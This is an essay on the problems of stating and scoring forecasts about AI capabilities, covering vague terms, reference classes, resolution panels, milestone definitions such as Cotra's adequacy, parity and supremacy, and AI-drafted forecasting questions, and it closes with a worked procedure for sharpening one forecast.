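Capabilities might still have a natural vocabulary. A useful test of a term is whether success at some of the tasks it covers predicts success at the rest. "Good at mathematics" passes this test fairly well for people, but terms that suit people needn't suit AI. For example, "AI research" covers both designing new evaluations, which models did badly, and the tasks with checkable answers on which METR found long time horizons. "Tasks with checkable answers" may therefore be a more natural category for current models, though a new training method could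 change that. Some capability terms are clearly better than others, but there is no settled list like the one for weather.

Forecasters can avoid Miller's problem by giving a probability to each complete combination of answers. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations, and renaming the combinations doesn't change their probabilities. One way to score such a forecast is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the combination that occurred. Lower scores are better. If forecaster A gave that combination 10% and forecaster B gave it 2%, they score 2.3 and 3.9 in either vocabulary.

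But this rule gives no credit for near misses. If A and B were each certain of their own theory, both gave the truth a probability of zero and get the worst possible score, so A no longer counts as closer to the truth than B. The method also quickly becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

### Which record applies to the next prediction

People usually look at a track record to judge how far to trust a forecaster's next prediction. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029 belongs to several groups of his predictions. It is one of his predictions about technology, of which he rates 86% as right and Armstrong's volunteers rate 42% as right. It was also made decades ahead, and more than half of his twenty-year predictions were strongly wrong. But it is about software, and the commenter who looked through the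 2019 set thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology.

Philosophers call this difficulty the *generality problem*. It arose as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out the objection in 1998 using the example of someone who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. The process that produced this belief is a case of seeing, of seeing through a window, and of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. Each type of process has its own success rate, so reliabilists have to specify which one determines whether the belief is justified. Conee and Feldman argued that nobody had found a principled way to do so.

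The problem closely resembles the reference class problem, but it concerns forecasts rather than the events they predict. Two people can agree on whether each of Kurzweil's past predictions was correct and still disagree about how reliable his next one is.

James Beebe's 2004 answer was to start by grouping beliefs that come from the same kind of mind using the same procedure to solve the same kind of problem. He would then divide that group by something close to Salmon's rule for reference classes, stopping when no relevant division changes the success rate. For Kurzweil, someone might start with all the forecasts he made by extending trends in computing, then separate ten-year forecasts from twenty-year ones if their success rates differ.

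Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected in 2013 that dividing beliefs into smaller groups may never stop at a useful point. With enough freedom to choose the dividing lines, someone can always separate the true beliefs from the false ones, and reliability then means only being right.

Forecasters can limit this by using only divisions they could have made before knowing the results, such as the subject or the number of years ahead. Beebe's method then gives reasonable advice, but it needs long records. Splitting the 12 predictions about 2025 into two groups would leave six in each, and a forecaster who is right 60% of the time still has an 18% chance of getting no more than two of six right.

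## Writing and judging forecasts with vague terms

Someone has to judge whether a forecast came true before adding it to a track record. Some forecasts have no correct verdict, even when the judge knows everything that happened.

The 2026 forecasting contest on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, included a question on whether an AI song would reach a top 20 before 2027. A reader asked whether a song would count if a person composed it and an AI sang it, if people rewrote lyrics that an AI had drafted, or if a musician chose a couple of backing loops from thousands that AI had made. "My estimates range from like 80% to 5%", the reader wrote, depending on the criteria.

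If the reader thought the 80% and 5% readings were equally likely to be the official one, the best single forecast would be 42.5%. That number would suggest deep uncertainty about the music charts, although the reader was fairly confident under either reading. Another commenter pointed out that the full criteria were one click away. Many forecasts about AI have no page of criteria, and having one doesn't guarantee that a question can be resolved. A third commenter was disappointed that the organisers had annulled a 2025 question about AI and a Starbucks order.

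### Four sharpenings of one forecast

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine distinguishes vague words from merely general ones. Suppose a number is defined as "nice" if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13. "Nice" is then vague, because the definition leaves out 13, 14 and 15. If a number is instead nice exactly when it is above 15, the word covers infinitely many numbers but isn't vague. A coarse capability description can also be precise. "An AI system will sell something to somebody by 2028" covers a huge range of cases, but almost anyone could judge whether it came true.

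A word can be vague about where a threshold lies, as "tall" is. It can also be vague about which features count and how much weight each gets, as "intelligent" is (Égré, *Vagueness*, 2026). Forecasts about AI often have both problems, because the forecaster states neither a pass mark nor a list of tasks.

Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it completely precise, false if it is false under all of them, and neither otherwise. Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism.

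The invented forecast "By the end of 2028, AI will be able to run a small online shop on its own" is vague even if everyone agrees that running a shop means ending a trial with a profit. It doesn't specify how long the trial lasts or whether the AI may ask the owner for advice. Two trial lengths, each with or without advice, give four more precise versions of the forecast. The table applies them to three possible outcomes.

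| Sharpening | AI makes a profit for a year without advice | AI makes a profit for a year with weekly advice, but goes bankrupt within three weeks without it | AI can't make a profit for even a month, with or without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, advice allowed | Right | Right | Wrong |
| One month, no advice | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| One year, advice allowed | Right | Right | Wrong |
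| One year, no advice | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Verdict by Fine's rule | Clearly right | Not settled | Clearly wrong |

In the middle outcome the forecast is right on two of the four sharpenings, but that doesn't make it half right, because the proportion depends on which sharpenings are listed. Adding a fifth, a six-month trial with advice, would raise it to three out of five. A judge can change a track record in the same way by splitting some predictions more finely than others.

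Fine has another objection to treating unsettled sentences as half true. Suppose a blob of paint is on the border between pink and red, and on the border between small and large. "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled, but "The blob is pink and red" is false because nothing can be both, even though the two halves of each sentence are unsettled. The status of the parts therefore doesn't determine the status of the whole sentence.

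Suppose an optimist predicted that AI would run the shop on its own and a sceptic predicted that it wouldn't. If the outcome is borderline, neither prediction has a settled verdict, but exactly one of them is right on every sharpening, meaning every acceptable way of making "on its own" precise. A judge comparing the two forecasters must therefore use the same sharpening for both, and a pundit who made both predictions at different times can't claim two successes.

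Some philosophers reject this picture and hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* calls this view the epistemic theory. On this theory, the shop forecast is either right or wrong in the middle outcome, but a judge still could not find out which.

### When "reasonable" is vague too

The rule depends on which sharpenings are reasonable (Fine's word is "admissible"), which is also vague. A one-year trial is a reasonable reading of the shop forecast and a hundred-year trial isn't, but a five-year trial is a borderline case. If the AI makes a profit for two years without advice and then fails, the forecast is unsettled if the five-year reading counts as reasonable and clearly right if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same difficulty with twilight, the borderline between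 day and night, because people are just as unsure when twilight begins.

Fine responds by treating anything that looks like a borderline case as a definite borderline case. A judge would include the five-year reading because it is doubtful, and would therefore mark the forecast as unsettled. This leaves fewer clear verdicts, but safer ones. Fine concedes that the set of admissible sharpenings might have no exact boundary, and that most people have no intuitions beyond two or three levels of borderline cases.

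The reply is good enough when the judge has no stake in the result. But if people can add doubtful readings after the deadline, a sceptic can stop almost any forecast from being clearly right, and an optimist can stop almost any from being clearly wrong. Forecasters should therefore list the sharpenings before anyone knows the outcome.

### Banning the disputed word

Two judges who know all the facts of the middle outcome could still disagree about whether the AI ran the shop "on its own". In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who agree about every movement can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel.

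Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and have the two sides look for a part of their original disagreement that they can state without it. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably only about the word. For example, people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet", but jurors who can't say "murderer" can still disagree about who held the knife.

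The two judges have nothing left to disagree about, because both accept that the AI made a profit for a year with weekly advice and went bankrupt without it.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed when AI would become "self-sufficient". Cotra thought it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years.

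If we banned the word "self-sufficient" and asked each of them when machines will be able to keep power stations, chip factories and data centres running without people, their dates would probably stay far apart, because they were already discussing AI that doesn't need humans. Cotra writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. But even tripling a ten-year forecast gives only 30 years, well short of Lee's 50, so most of this disagreement seems to be about the facts.

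Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions. "Self-sufficient-1" could mean that AI needs no people, and "self-sufficient-2" that it needs people only to carry out its instructions. Cotra raised the second possibility in the interview and expects at least one such weaker milestone to be more directly relevant to policymakers. If Cotra and Lee gave similar dates for the weaker version and very different dates for the stronger one, they would know they disagreed mainly about robots.

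The same test can expose agreement that is only verbal. Two people who both predict AGI by 2030 may discover, once they can't use the term, that they expect quite different things.

The test has two limits. A bet is a contract, and wording matters in contracts, so showing that a dispute is verbal doesn't settle who should pay. Some words may also be so basic that a language has no other way to state the disagreement. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English, but a forecast that AI will be conscious might be an example.

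### Clairvoyants and panels

The clairvoyance test catches verbal disputes in advance. The shop forecast fails it, because a clairvoyant would know exactly what the AI did but not what the forecaster meant by "on its own".

A question can pass this test and still be unresolvable in practice, because a clairvoyant might know an answer that a real judge has no permitted way to find. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert carefully check 100 questions written by AI, the expert concluded that three needed annulling because the data wasn't available. A US government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting it, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish the required figures.

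The test is also little help with claims about what AI *could* do. Cotra thinks AI agents probably can't yet carry on AI research without people, but isn't certain. No company would hand over its research when AI could only barely manage it, so the milestone could pass unnoticed, and a clairvoyant who sees only what actually happens would miss it too.

Some forecasters leave the decision to a panel, as LEAP did when it asked whether more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. A larger panel will usually be more accurate if panellists are estimating a fact, but if they are applying a vague word, their votes mostly reflect how people use it. Suppose 60% of qualified people would say that an AI ran a shop on its own. A randomly chosen panel of five would rule the other way about 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15% of the time. Publishing the vote lets readers see that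 a three-to-two ruling might easily have gone the other way.

Panels of similar judges also make similar mistakes. Bosse and colleagues used three agents, all based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to resolve their 1,499 questions, and the agents disagreed on 131. Claude Opus 4.5 then voted on those. When the Gemini agents had a majority, Opus sided with it 74% of the time. All five annulments came from Opus. The Gemini agents would have annulled no questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

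### Milestones at several grains

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI and argued that people should state clearer milestones regardless. A later post defines three milestones for the automation of any field. AI reaches *adequacy* when the field could make some progress, however slow, with no people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when the field would do better without people, as in chess, where a human partner is now a hindrance.

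Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Any of the three dates would be a reasonable answer to the question of when AI will automate AI research. Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation" lies somewhere beyond parity. Under that definition, AI research is fully automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra calls pretty arbitrary.

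A set of milestones shows how much the date depends on the definition, but people can still quote whichever milestone suits them. Using a set also doesn't make any single milestone easier to observe.

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced "AGI" with milestones defined by what an AI system could do inside a company. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes one of these, the "Automated Coder", as able to replace an AGI project's entire coding staff. A footnote gives a weaker test, in which the AI, working alone with 5% of the project's computing power, only has to match the productivity of the human coders working without AI.

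These tests can give different results. Suppose a company's human coders would produce 100 units of work a week without AI, its AI would produce 100 without them, and together they produce 300. The AI passes the footnote's test, but firing the coders would cut output by two thirds, so few managers would say coding had been fully automated. The footnote's test is close to Cotra's parity, while "full automation" sounds more like supremacy.

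The project's earlier milestone was much harder to reach. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defined a "superhuman coder" as a system that would let a company run 30 agents for every human research engineer, on 5% of its computing budget. On average, each agent would have to complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Someone who compares an old date for the superhuman coder with a new date for the Automated Coder may think the forecasters changed their views when the definition changed. The AI Futures Project avoids this by comparing its old and new models on the same milestone, the superhuman coder.

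Even a clear definition needs a link to something measurable. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's time horizons, and Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or a hundred years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or three years at a doubling time of 3.6 months. In 2026, according to the project, he cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the same doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by almost six months.

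A forecast's date can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for relying too much on one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether successive doublings get easier. Changing that parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Defining a capability by behaviour can make it easier to judge whether a forecast was correct, but it doesn't make the date more certain.

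### Questions written by AI

Bosse and colleagues also tested whether AI can draft the questions. Their agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other agents then rejected questions that seemed poor, ambiguous or hard to settle. About 11% remained after duplicates were also removed.

They estimate from the expert's check of 100 questions that 3.9% of the finished questions need annulling and that the AI judges get 4.9% of verdicts wrong. The sample was small, so the first figure could be from 1.1% to 8.4% and the second from 1.6% to 9.8%. Metaculus's historical annulment rate of about 8% lies inside the first range, so AI may not be better than people at writing questions that don't need annulling. In a separate review, outside forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

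These error rates are low enough to be useful, but they apply only to questions that passed the filters. Most of those questions were about subjects such as regulation, court cases, economic statistics and hurricanes, and none of the 12 topic groups was about AI capabilities. The team gave clarity priority over relevance to decisions. A system like this would probably discard the shop forecast or replace it with a question about one company's published sales.

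### Rigour and relevance

Philip Tetlock calls the underlying problem a trade-off between rigour and relevance. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner admit that nobody can score forecasts on the big question of how a stand-off with North Korea will turn out. People can score forecasts on whether North Korea will test a rocket within three months, but that question matters much less. Tetlock's solution is to ask a cluster of small questions about rocket launches, nuclear tests, shelling and so on. The more of these events happen, the more likely a bad outcome becomes.

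Some evidence suggests that small questions help forecasters. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI system research and answer three to five related questions before each of 500 forecasts, its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Part of the gain may have come from doing the extra research two days later. The main questions already had precise criteria, so the experiment doesn't show that a cluster of small questions can settle a vague one.

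A small question is useful to the extent that its answer should change people's confidence in a broad forecast. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 50% chance of being right. If the answer to a small question would be "yes" in 90% of the cases where the forecast is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, a "yes" raises the probability only to 60%. Another question could be just as easy to judge but have figures of 90% and 10%, in which case a "yes" raises the probability to 90%.

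The best argument for rigour is that nobody can learn from forecasts that can't turn out wrong. If a pundit says AI will "transform" office work, almost any later event will fit, so the pundit will never have a reason to reconsider. Vague criteria also favour whoever argues most persuasively afterwards. A precise question may be narrower than people wanted, but they can at least tell when an answer to it is wrong.

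The best argument for relevance is that a correct answer to the wrong question can mislead people who have to act on it. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a machine passes it, and people decide that it never required intelligence. When computers learned to play chess, people said they were only searching through moves. This reversal can be an excuse for changing the standard, but it can also happen because the test covered only part of what people meant by intelligence.

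AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* points out that the atomic bomb was a good milestone because an explosion is unmistakable and the weapon had an immediate effect on the world. It argues that AGI would have neither property. Forecasters can find AI events that are easy to observe, such as test scores, and others that have large effects, but they will rarely find one that meets both conditions.

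A vague forecast can also be informative even if it can't be scored. Égré explains that someone who hears that a person is tall can't rule out any particular height, but should put more probability on greater heights. Similarly, a shopkeeper who hears that AI has a 70% chance of running a small shop on its own learns something about what to expect.

Rigour seems more important for comparing forecasters, because a forecast can't be scored until someone decides whether it was correct, while relevance is more important for deciding what to do. One question often can't serve both purposes well, which is a good reason to write more than one.

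### A procedure

A forecaster should begin by writing down what the forecast is for. A shop owner deciding whether to hire an assistant can give the AI advice, so the versions of the forecast that allow advice matter most. A tax authority worried about unsupervised businesses needs the versions that forbid advice.

The next step is to fix the dimensions of grain before the outcome is known. For the shop, the forecaster could specify:

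- **Range of tasks:** ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers for a shop with at least 20 products
- **Pass mark:** a profit after paying for the AI, in at least three of five shops
- **Conditions and cost:** $5,000 of starting money, with a packing company to handle the goods
- **Population:** any AI system on sale to the public
- **Autonomy:** one version with advice from the owner and one without
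- **Acceptance by others:** none required beyond the customers' purchases

The length of the trial also varies, because readers could reasonably disagree about it. The forecaster then gives each version its own probability, making sure that a harder version never gets a higher one. After the deadline, the judge publishes every verdict. In the middle outcome from earlier, the results might look like this:

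| Version | Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, advice allowed | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| One month, no advice | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| One year, advice allowed | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| One year, no advice | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The verdict depends on advice, not on the length of the trial, so the shop owner and the tax authority each get a clear answer. The average score is 0.115 regardless of which version a judge would have preferred. The four versions should count as one entry in a track record.
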